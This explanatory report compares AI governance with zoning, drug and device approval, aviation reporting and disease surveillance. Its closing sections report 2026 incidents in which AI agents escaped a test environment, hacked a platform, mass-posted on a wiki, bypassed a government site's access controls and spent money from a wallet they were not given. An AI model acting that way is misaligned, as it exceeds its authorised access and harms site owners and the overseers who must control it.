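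### Refusals and moratoria in 2025 and 2026

Local governments moved in the opposite direction from Washington, though estimates of how many adopted moratoria vary widely. In late July 2026, Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) put the number at 100 or more, while the Bipartisan Policy Center, as S&P Global reported, identified 54. The National League of Cities found at least 76 attempts to impose moratoria or permanent bans, most of them successful, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). The gap probably reflects different definitions and incomplete records, since no official body collects these votes.

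In September 2026, Palm Beach County, Florida, adopted a typical moratorium, which stopped new large AI data centres for a year while officials researched and drafted rules (Dorsainvil, 2026, *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium*). Some places acted before any developer had applied. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists a six-month pause in Harpersville, Alabama, and a pause in Independence County, Arkansas, that lasts through 2031 because of limited water. A pause that long is close to a ban. Forsyth County, North Carolina, rejected a moratorium after its attorney warned of lawsuits (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*).

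New York became the first state with a data centre moratorium in July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for facilities of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. The state had not attracted the largest facilities, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026), so the pause may have had little effect on the industry. Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium earlier that year, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill.

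These measures have stopped some data centers. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported that the same tracker counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next quarter. Another firm, Relae, counts only projects canceled after community opposition. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae counted 16 of these in the third quarter, worth $64 billion, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

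Planning control now applies to data centres and works more or less as designed, because councils can refuse projects and developers have to take their decisions into account. Its effect on the AI industry as a whole is much less clear. The figures don't include the number of projects that went ahead, so they can't be used to calculate a refusal rate, and a developer refused in one county may build in the next. The figures also don't show whether a refusal led any company to train a model later or differently.

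### Why a planning permit says nothing about the model

A planning committee approves a data centre, usually years before its tenants have decided which models to train there. Tenants can use the same chips to train a cancer-screening tool or a model that can plan a cyberattack, with the same noise at the site boundary and similar electricity use. They can then copy the finished model to computers anywhere in the world.

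Planners also lack the legal authority to go further. In Britain, a condition on planning permission must serve a planning purpose and relate to the development. American zoning is based on a local government's power to regulate land for public health, safety and welfare, and a court would probably overturn a permit refusal based on what a tenant's software might do elsewhere.

Many objectors care about more than noise. Brookings mentions fears about jobs and the power of technology companies, alongside worries about electricity bills and water. A council hearing is one of the few places where the decision is made by people residents can vote out. But a local refusal affects careful and careless developers alike, and it gives neither a reason to test a model better. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would link data centres to AI safety directly.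 It would halt data centres above 20 megawatts that use certain high-performance equipment, as well as facilities that develop or run AI models at scale, until Congress passes comprehensive AI safety legislation. The halt would put pressure on Congress to act, but the safety rules would still have to be written separately.

### Does the AI Act work like a zoning code?

A zoning code can also be a model for rules about what people do with AI. The AI Act's categories have fairly close counterparts in land use:

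| Zoning | Nearest equivalent in the AI Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Banned practices, such as social scoring | A zoning ban covers one district; the Act's bans cover the whole EU |
| Use by right | Unregulated systems, such as spam filters | Officials still check a building's plans; nobody checks the filter |
| Conditional permit | High-risk systems | Officials grant the permit; most high-risk providers assess their own compliance |
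| Variance | Exemption for narrow procedural tasks | An owner must apply; a provider judges for itself |
| Older building that breaks a new rule | System already on the market when the duties begin | Little: both generally keep their status until a major change, though public authorities using AI face a later deadline |
| Change of use | Deployer gives a system a new, high-risk purpose | Neighbours can often see a building's new use; software's new use may be invisible |

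The comparison with zoning works reasonably well for AI that helps make decisions about people. CV-sorting software has a stated purpose, and its provider can look up employment in the Act's list much as a builder looks up a district. This has the advantage Cheshire sees in rule-based planning: people know which rules apply before they spend money. Enforcement is weaker, because an official must approve a conditional permit before construction begins, whereas most high-risk AI will reach the market on the provider's own assessment.

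Timing is another difference. A zoning moratorium stops building until the rules are ready, but when the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, it let companies keep selling those systems.

The comparison mostly fails for frontier models, because zoning works by separation. Fairfax County can protect homes from noise by keeping data centres 200 feet away, since noise fades with distance. Distance does not reduce the harm from a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers. Officials also cannot put the model in a suitable district, because its users are in many countries and change its use whenever they type a different request.

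The AI Act's computation threshold for general-purpose models resembles Fairfax County's use of floor area as a rough measure of the trouble a building may cause. The computation threshold goes out of date faster, because AI developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. AI companies have also begun to restrict some hacking-related functions to vetted security researchers. This resembles a conditional permit, except that the company writes the conditions, grants the permit and profits from the use.

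### Sandboxes and growth zones

Some governments set special conditions for AI rather than setting aside places for it. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected companies test a product for a limited time under supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. Britain's financial regulator opened the best-known early example in 2016. About 90% of the firms that completed tests in its first group continued towards a wider launch, and economists at the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that entering the sandbox increased the capital a firm raised by about 15%. These figures suggest that sandboxes help companies, although the regulator had chosen promising firms to begin with. They do not show whether customers were safer.

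The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. Participants who follow the supervisor's guidance in good faith are exempt from administrative fines but remain liable for any damage they cause. Spain ran an early pilot with twelve high-risk systems. In December 2025 it published sixteen guides based on the pilot, which other companies can use.

Norway's data protection authority has published more revealing results, from a sandbox it opened before the AI Act existed. One participant, the national welfare agency, wanted to predict how long people on sick leave would stay off work so that its advisers could avoid unnecessary meetings. The authority and the agency concluded in 2022 that the agency could probably use such a model lawfully, but that its right to train the model on past claimants' records was doubtful. A sandbox can evidently reveal a serious legal problem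 early enough to act on it. But this result took close work on a single system with a known purpose, which a regulator could not easily repeat for every use of a frontier model.

Utah's AI office can agree to suspend particular state requirements for a company. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Such a trial can be kept small because patients have to come to the service, but a general-purpose model that is already on sale has no comparable boundary.

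In January 2025 the UK government announced AI Growth Zones, where it helps data centre developers with planning and grid connections, and named Culham in Oxfordshire as the first. The zones are not regulatory sandboxes, because a model trained inside one is subject to the same law as a model trained elsewhere. Ministers have also overruled councils outside the zones. In May 2025, for example, the government approved a data centre at Abbots Langley, Hertfordshire, that the local council had refused.

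### Would permits for AI repeat the failures of housing?

Writers who do compare AI with land use tend to do so as a warning. The R Street Institute's *Regulatory Issues For AI Are The Same Ones For Housing* draws on an exchange with Adam Thierer, an analyst at the institute, which favours limited government. He argues that officials can never know enough about complex technologies to plan them well, and that established interests and excessive caution favour stability over progress. The piece makes the same complaint about rules on the height and bulk of buildings.

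Housing provides evidence for this worry. Cheshire explains that a new building imposes noise and crowding on a few neighbours, who organise against it, while its benefits reach many people who hardly notice them. The more local the decision, the more power the objectors have. Discretion over planning permission also adds risk, so developers need a higher expected profit and drop projects that would otherwise be worth building.

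Discretionary permission also favours applicants with influence. In London, where councillors judge designs, skyscrapers by architects who had won a major lifetime award were 17 storeys taller than others. In Chicago, where a building that meets the code gets its permit, winning such an award made no difference to height. An AI regulator with wide discretion might likewise favour companies that can hire famous safety researchers and former officials. Berliner and colleagues similarly argue that small businesses can least afford the consultants and lawyers needed for a long permit process.

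Cheshire's evidence counts much more against official discretion and local control than against requiring permission. He thinks clear rules reduce risk for property developers. Events in Peculiar, Missouri, support his view. The city changed its code to allow data centres, then reversed the change after protests, which left investors unable to proceed. For AI, this would favour national criteria published in advance, with deadlines for the regulator's decision. Such criteria are easier to write for CV-sorting software than for frontier models, because developers discover some of a frontier model's abilities only after training it.

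A county is likely to refuse data centres too often because their burdens are local and their benefits widespread. A regulator of frontier models might instead approve too much, because the risk is widespread and the applicant would have the best-organised lobby. Developers have already shown some skill at influencing decisions on data centres, and their secrecy agreements with local officials have led some states to restrict such agreements.

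Housing reformers have usually tried to move decisions up to state governments, which feel less pressure from neighbours. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) finds this fairly successful for homes but casts doubt on it for data centres, because governors are now restricting them too. *How Trump can fight data center bans* (Overcash, 2026) argues that the president already has the legal tools to override state moratoria. Reason cites a more limited precedent, the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which left towns in charge of where phone masts go but forbade them to refuse one over radio emissions that meet federal limits. Congress could divide responsibility for AI in the same way, with councils regulating the data centre and a national body regulating the model. This works for masts because a federal agency sets the emission limits, but no federal statute yet gives an agency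 the job of setting limits for AI models.

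## Can AI models be approved before release as medicines are?

Congress has required American companies since 1938 to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe before they sell it, and since 1962 to show that it also works. This rule is known as premarket approval, and the FDA applies a looser version of it to medical software that contains AI. No American agency has a similar power over frontier models, although in 2026 the government used other powers to take two of them off the market for nearly three weeks.

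### How a drug reaches the market

A company first tests a new compound in the laboratory and on animals. It then asks the FDA for permission to test the compound on people, and trials can begin unless the FDA objects within 30 days. An ethics board must also approve the research plan. Trials usually run in three phases. The trial sizes and lengths in the table come from *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. The success rates come from the industry analysis *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (BIO, 2021).

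| Stage | Participants | Usual length | Main question | Drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Fewer than 100 | Several months | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Up to 2 years | Does it seem to work, and with what side effects? | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Up to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Does it work, and what harm does it do? | 58% |
| FDA review | None | 6 to 10 months | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 91% |

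About 8% of drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market, based on multiplying the success rates for each stage. The FDA turns down only about one finished application in ten. Companies abandon most of the other drugs earlier, because they fail in trials or no longer look profitable. But few companies would pay for a phase 3 trial if they could sell the drug without one.

Before the main trials, the company and the FDA agree on the endpoints, the outcomes the trials will measure, such as survival after two years. This stops the company from searching the results afterwards for an outcome that happened to improve. After the trials, FDA reviewers examine the data themselves, sometimes inspect the company's records and sites, and can consult a committee of outside experts. If they approve the drug, they also approve its label, which lists its uses, doses and warnings. The company may not promote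 the drug for any other use.

Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a side effect occurs in a proportion p of patients, the chance that none of n participants has it is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n. If none of the 3,000 people in a trial has a given side effect, regulators can therefore be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one person in 1,000. This is one reason they keep collecting reports of harm after approval.

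### Medical devices and clearance by similarity

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Most Class I devices, such as bandages, go on sale without any review. Class II includes infusion pumps and most diagnostic software. To get clearance for one of these, the maker usually has to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, meaning that it has the same intended use and that any new technology doesn't raise different questions of safety. Class III covers devices that support life or could cause severe harm, such as pacemakers. These need full approval, generally with clinical trials. A new device of low or moderate risk that resembles nothing on the market can take a separate route, called De Novo, and makers of later products can then cite it as a precedent.

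Clearing a device because it resembles an earlier one saves time and money, but small differences can add up over successive devices. DePuy's ASR XL hip implant reached American patients this way, without a clinical trial. The company recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of them worldwide. A developer that releases a new AI model every few months could argue each time that the model differs little from the last one.

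### What happened with AI medical devices

By July 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. It cleared nearly all of them on the basis of their similarity to earlier devices. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that only about 2% of stand-alone medical software falls into Class III, the highest-risk category.

Software makers want to keep improving their products, but a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new submission to the FDA. In 2022 Congress wrote the predetermined change control plan into law as an alternative. With its original application, the maker submits a list of the changes it expects to make, the method for making and testing each one, and an analysis of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

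Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might let the maker retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner and release the new version, as long as it misses no more strokes than the old one on a fixed set of test scans. The maker could not use the plan to add tumour detection, because a new use needs a new authorisation.

These plans solve much of the problem of products that change after someone has checked them. But they depend on a maker who can describe a change beforehand and knows which test would show that it had gone wrong. A frontier developer can describe its next training run but can't list all the abilities the run will produce.

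The evidence behind medical AI devices is much thinner than for drugs. *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the public summaries of 130 devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. The makers of 126 devices, including all 54 that the paper classed as high-risk, had tested the software only on existing data, without following new patients. The summaries for 93 devices reported no testing at more than one site. Testing at several sites matters because the researchers also trained their own models to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays, and these did substantially worse on images from other hospitals.

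*Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (2024) looked for published studies of 521 authorised devices. It found no clinical validation data for 226 of them, or 43%, and randomised trials for only 22. Testing on old scans has some value, since a stroke looks the same on a scan whenever the software reads it, but it can't show whether doctors who see the software's alerts treat patients better.

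*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) linked 60 of 950 such devices, about 6%, to 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation. A software recall may mean only that the maker installs a correction, and recalls also show that someone is still checking the devices after release. But more testing before sale might have caught the errors that came to light within a year.

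Premarket review now applies to medical AI, and companies comply with it. But the FDA's power to refuse a product has not led companies to produce the kind of evidence required for drugs, because Congress and the FDA ask for much less evidence for most devices.

### Two proposals for general-purpose models

Calls for an "FDA for AI" became common in 2023. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a Senate hearing in May that an FDA-like safety review before wide release should be the top priority. In a federal consultation on AI accountability, 43 submissions mentioned the FDA. Few of these calls went into detail.

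The Ada Lovelace Institute tried to work out how approval could operate, using a literature review and interviews with 20 experts. It judged that the most capable models were at least as complex as Class III medical devices, more novel, and potentially as dangerous. It proposed that a regulator approve each model before release, with the help of third-party audits, and that existing agencies separately approve its use in high-risk fields such as medicine. Developers would tell the regulator about large training runs in advance, report incidents and near misses, and withdraw a model that proved harmful. This would need a well-funded regulator. The FDA had a budget of about $8 billion in 2023, around half of it from fees that companies must pay.

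In August 2024 AI Now, the institute that had earlier adapted environmental assessment to algorithms, published *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, which drew on a discussion among people with experience in government, medicine, law and computer science. The paper focuses more on the principles behind the FDA than on designing a copy of it. It stresses that the agency's control over sales makes companies produce information that would otherwise not exist, and that companies have to prove a benefit as well as safety.

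Neither proposal became law. Drug approval relies on a defined use, a measurable benefit, a suitable trial population and a ban on sale without permission, all of which are hard to apply to a general-purpose model.

FDA reviewers judge a drug for the uses on its label. Doctors also prescribe drugs for other uses, and Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that these made up about a fifth of prescriptions from American office-based doctors. But a doctor still has to decide that the drug suits the patient, and a trial can test the labelled use. The developer of a general-purpose model could list thousands of uses or none. Ada's second point of approval deals with this quite well, since a hospital or benefits office can say what it will use the model for. Approving the model itself remains difficult because developers won't seek approval for harmful uses such as planning cyberattacks, so the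 regulator would have to search for dangerous abilities instead of checking a claimed use.

Measuring the benefit is harder still. The FDA approves chemotherapy drugs that make patients very ill because trials show that the drugs help patients live longer. Programmers, schoolchildren and lonely people get different benefits from the same chatbot, and no single endpoint measures them all. A regulator could therefore cap the risk, but it could not weigh risk against benefit as the FDA does. AI Now's emphasis on benefit is much better suited to systems that make decisions about people. A regulator could ask the vendor of CV-sorting software to show that the software picks better employees than recruiters do on their own. Vendors rarely have to prove that their products work, so requiring such proof may be the most useful part of drug approval to borrow.

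Ada illustrates a trial with imaginary software that finds a vein for taking blood. The maker tests it on 50 patients in each of 15 clinics and aims for 98% accuracy. With 750 patients, the margin of error would be about one percentage point (slightly more if clinics differ), provided that future patients resemble those in the trial. Misuse of a frontier model doesn't meet that kind of condition, because an attacker can try thousands of requests until one works and then share it with others. So if a developer tests 3,000 harmful requests and the model refuses them all, the test has not shown that the failure rate will stay below one in 1,000.

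A legislature could easily copy the ban on selling unapproved medicines, but it would protect people less when applied to AI models. Unlike a drug in a warehouse, an unreleased model can do harm, because its developer can use it internally and thieves can copy it. A regulator can also order a drug off the shelves, but it can't recall a model once the developer has published its weights. Ada says that approval works best once a risk is identifiable and before it can spread. The risks from some abilities of frontier models may not be identifiable until they can already spread.

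China has tried something close to premarket approval for general-purpose models. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of the questions it should not answer. Much of the standard concerns political content. Approval before release is evidently practical when the regulator picks one property, tests it with questions and sets a pass mark, but a model that passes may still be easy to misuse.

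The Ada Lovelace Institute warns about the cost of pre-release approval and regulators' dependence on industry expertise. It suggests lighter requirements for small companies with few users, though a model's danger does not depend much on how many customers it has. The FDA's record shows how dependence on companies can go wrong. In 1995 it approved the painkiller OxyContin with a label stating that the drug's slow absorption was "believed to reduce" its potential for abuse, though no trial had tested that claim.

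### What the US government did in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with far stronger hacking abilities than its predecessors. According to an analysis in the law and policy journal Just Security, people in Washington discussed an FDA for AI for some weeks. President Trump decided against it, at least officially, when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners". Because the 30 days come before this early,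 limited release, they may end well before the public gets the model. Under its own terms, the order also cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

Just Security's analysis found that the order nonetheless created part of what a mandatory system would need, a government test for when a model becomes dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several possible gaps: developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The test also covers only hacking, so a model that helped someone make a biological weapon could pass it.

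Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to the German broadcaster DW. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic withdrew the models for all users, presumably because it could not reliably tell which ones were American.

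Amazon had apparently reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, called the government's decision arbitrary because it was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. The article added that the government's existing dispute with Anthropic made the motive hard to judge.

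In late June officials let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, and on 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. He cited an official evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, in what *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called a fragile truce.

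On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to do so. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news", since the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to launch the model broadly.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events amount to licensing in practice, because a request to delay a model is hard to refuse when the government has just forced a competitor's model off the market. The think tank is a progressive critic of the administration, but OpenAI's statement supports its account of the GPT-5.6 launch. The think tank also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.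 It objects to the president holding this power alone and using it in secret.

### How the 2026 system compares with drug approval

The government finished its AI framework in August but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages of records, which disclosed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In early November the administration was still withholding the key documents, despite a September agreement with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

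| | Drug approval | US system for frontier models, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute that bans sale without approval | A voluntary framework, with export controls as a possible threat |
| Published criteria | Yes, in law, regulations and guidance | No; the test is classified and the framework secret |
| Evidence required | Trials with endpoints agreed beforehand | Access to the model; no public list of tests or pass marks |
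| Harms considered | Any harm to patients, weighed against benefit | Hacking, under the June order |
| Reasons for decisions | Published for approvals, and since 2025 for many refusals | A few public statements |
| Appeal | A hearing at the FDA, then a federal court | The order creates no enforceable rights; export law largely excludes ordinary judicial review |

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers might learn from them. A drug company gains no similar advantage from knowing that a trial will count heart attacks. This justifies keeping the test questions secret, but not the procedure, the deadlines or the list of officials who decide. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, published by Lawfare in October, pointed out that outsiders did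 not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. It was also unclear whether a participating company could share a model with other governments, which matters to Britain's AI Security Institute because it tests frontier models too. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent support for the licensing argument.

Even if the criteria are published, choosing them is difficult. A computation threshold is easy to check, but according to an article in Tech Policy Press, developers can stay just below it or add abilities through later training that uses little computation. The article recommends using any such threshold only to select models for closer testing, and providing authority to update it. Deciding what needs review is easier in drug law, because a company generally knows when it has a new drug.

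The assessors' independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. FDA commissioners also answer to the president, but career scientists usually make approval decisions, and the published evidence makes political interference easier to spot.

The 2026 measures led OpenAI to hold back a launch and Anthropic to accept new commitments, which is more than most impact assessments have achieved. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone is safer as a result, because they can't see what officials tested or what the companies fixed.

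A permanent system would need a firmer legal basis. Another analysis in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block mandatory licensing unless the administration could point to an existing statute or Congress passed a new one. Even a new statute might not be able to copy the FDA's most important rule, which puts the burden of proof on the company. If the courts decide that AI software or its output is protected speech, a licensing law would probably need clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge. The Supreme Court set similar rules for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* in 1965, and it put the burden of proof on the censor.

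## What do disease surveillance and biosafety offer AI governance?

Medicines regulators use post-market surveillance to find harms too rare to show up in trials, and frontier AI developers now have somewhat similar reporting duties. The EU has required them to report serious incidents since August 2025, and California since January 2026. But California's requirement did not cover the most prominent incident of 2026, and outside researchers revealed another incident before its developer did. Biosafety officers have had a more direct influence, because Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels on the biosafety levels they use.

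### How surveillance finds a rare harm

In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Five of the roughly 10,000 infants who received it in trials had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction. That was too few cases to distinguish from chance. By July 1999 doctors and others had sent 15 reports of intussusception to the national reporting system for vaccines. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to stop using RotaShield while it investigated. Its staff compared infants with the obstruction to similar infants without it, and estimated that the vaccine caused about one case per 10,000 infants. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

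The investigators needed a case definition, a rule for what counts as a case. Without one, two clinics may count different illnesses under the same name. For many years the CDC's clinical definition of measles was a rash lasting at least three days, a temperature of at least 38.3°C, and a cough, runny nose or red eyes.

Drug regulators also need reports of harm. American drug companies must tell the FDA about serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days, but doctors and patients report voluntarily. In the studies Hazell and Shakir reviewed in 2006, the median share of drug reactions that went unreported was 94%.

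Finally, they needed a denominator, the number of people exposed. About 1.5 million doses had been given by then, so 15 reports meant a reporting rate about 100 times lower than if only 15,000 doses had been given.

### The proportional reporting ratio, worked through

Regulators often lack a good count of users, so they compare reports with other reports. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) asks whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product:

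PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Suppose a regulator collected complaints about chatbots. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Reports of self-harm | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | a = 40 | b = 960 | 1,000 |
| All other chatbots | c = 100 | d = 9,900 | 10,000 |

Self-harm accounts for 4% of the reports about chatbot A and 1% of the reports about the others, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 4. Under a common screening rule, analysts investigate a product and harm pairing if it has at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts depart from those expected by chance. Here it is about 65, so chatbot A is well worth investigating.

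But the ratio does not show that chatbot A is more dangerous. Suppose it has 20 million users and the other chatbots have 40 million between them. Then it has 2 reports of self-harm per million users, while the others have 2.5. Its PRR is high only because its users complain less about everything else. If the company fixed a billing fault and chatbot A's other reports fell from 960 to 360, its PRR would jump to 10 without any change in self-harm.

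The PRR cannot establish cause either. People already in distress may prefer chatbot A, and a newspaper story about one death can prompt dozens of reports. The ratio can also miss a real danger. If every chatbot raised the risk of self-harm equally, chatbot A's PRR would probably be close to 1.

AI companies could give investigators much better data than this, because they know how many users they have and often keep the conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This rate has a proper denominator, the number of weekly users, but it does not show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse. OpenAI also chose the definition and did the counting.

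### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood how low the controller's clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake, narrowly missed the mountain and told their own company, but the warning never reached TWA.

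The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports in 1976 and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its analysts remove identifying details and warn the industry about urgent hazards. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

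These confidential reports have no reliable denominator either, since nobody knows how many mistakes pilots don't report. They are valuable because they explain how near misses happen. Aviation has a separate compulsory system for accidents, in which operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board, whose investigators work independently of the FAA.

The same immunity would make sense for an engineer at an AI company who reports that her team skipped a safety check. It is harder to justify for the company itself. A pilot is usually aboard the aircraft and shares the danger, but an AI company's mistakes can mainly harm people outside it, who may want compensation.

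### What AI incident databases and laws count

Public databases of AI incidents mostly depend on the news. Volunteers and editors have built the AI Incident Database since 2020, and the OECD runs a monitor that uses software to sort news stories. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, including injury, violations of rights and damage to property. The OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) applies that definition to a July outage and finds none of these harms. Part of the entry is an AI-generated summary.

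Databases like these can show that a kind of harm exists, but a rise in entries may only reflect journalists' growing interest in AI. They also miss unpublicized failures, such as a wrongly refused benefit claim, which the benefits office is much better placed to count.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned from outside experts, suggested that the state could keep a public registry of incidents involving frontier models, like those for aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. The law that followed, SB 53, makes much less public. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate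 authority within 24 hours. The office must review the reports, but the public cannot obtain them under the state's records law. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised totals each year.

The case definition is narrow. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, lists three kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and loss of control that causes death or injury. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The statute adds a fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

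In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. State officials said the hack did not meet the threshold in SB 53, California's AI safety law (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, argued that the governor should have signed his broader 2024 bill instead. The following month, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). The law's threshold depends so heavily on death and injury that it leaves out near misses, the events from which aviation learns most. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues 2026) likewise concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough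 information about serious incidents. This advice is also relevant to New York and Illinois, which have adopted similar frameworks.

The EU's definition is broader and includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report such incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets the deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives them as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm, after the provider becomes aware of the incident.

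### The agent incidents of 2026

The first public test of the European duty involved DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web writes that the company had treated the Hugging Face hack as a security incident but the wiki episode more like a research finding.

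The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI reported before or after the researchers published. There is also no public answer on whether the episode was a "serious incident" under the Act.

On 16 September OpenAI introduced a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six initial reports. By 16 October it had published 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) found that most of the incidents had happened in May or June and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one that OpenAI rated "critical", an agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning included repeated questions about whether this was ethical.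 In another, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it and spent money from it.

The reports contain details that a count alone would leave out. In the hospital case, the AI model that graded the agent's work did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem, which matters because grades influence which behaviour a model learns to repeat. OpenAI says it has since improved the grading, extended its monitoring and cut off live internet access during training and evaluation. These are real changes in conduct, but the company made them after public embarrassment, and it is hard to say how much the reporting contributed.

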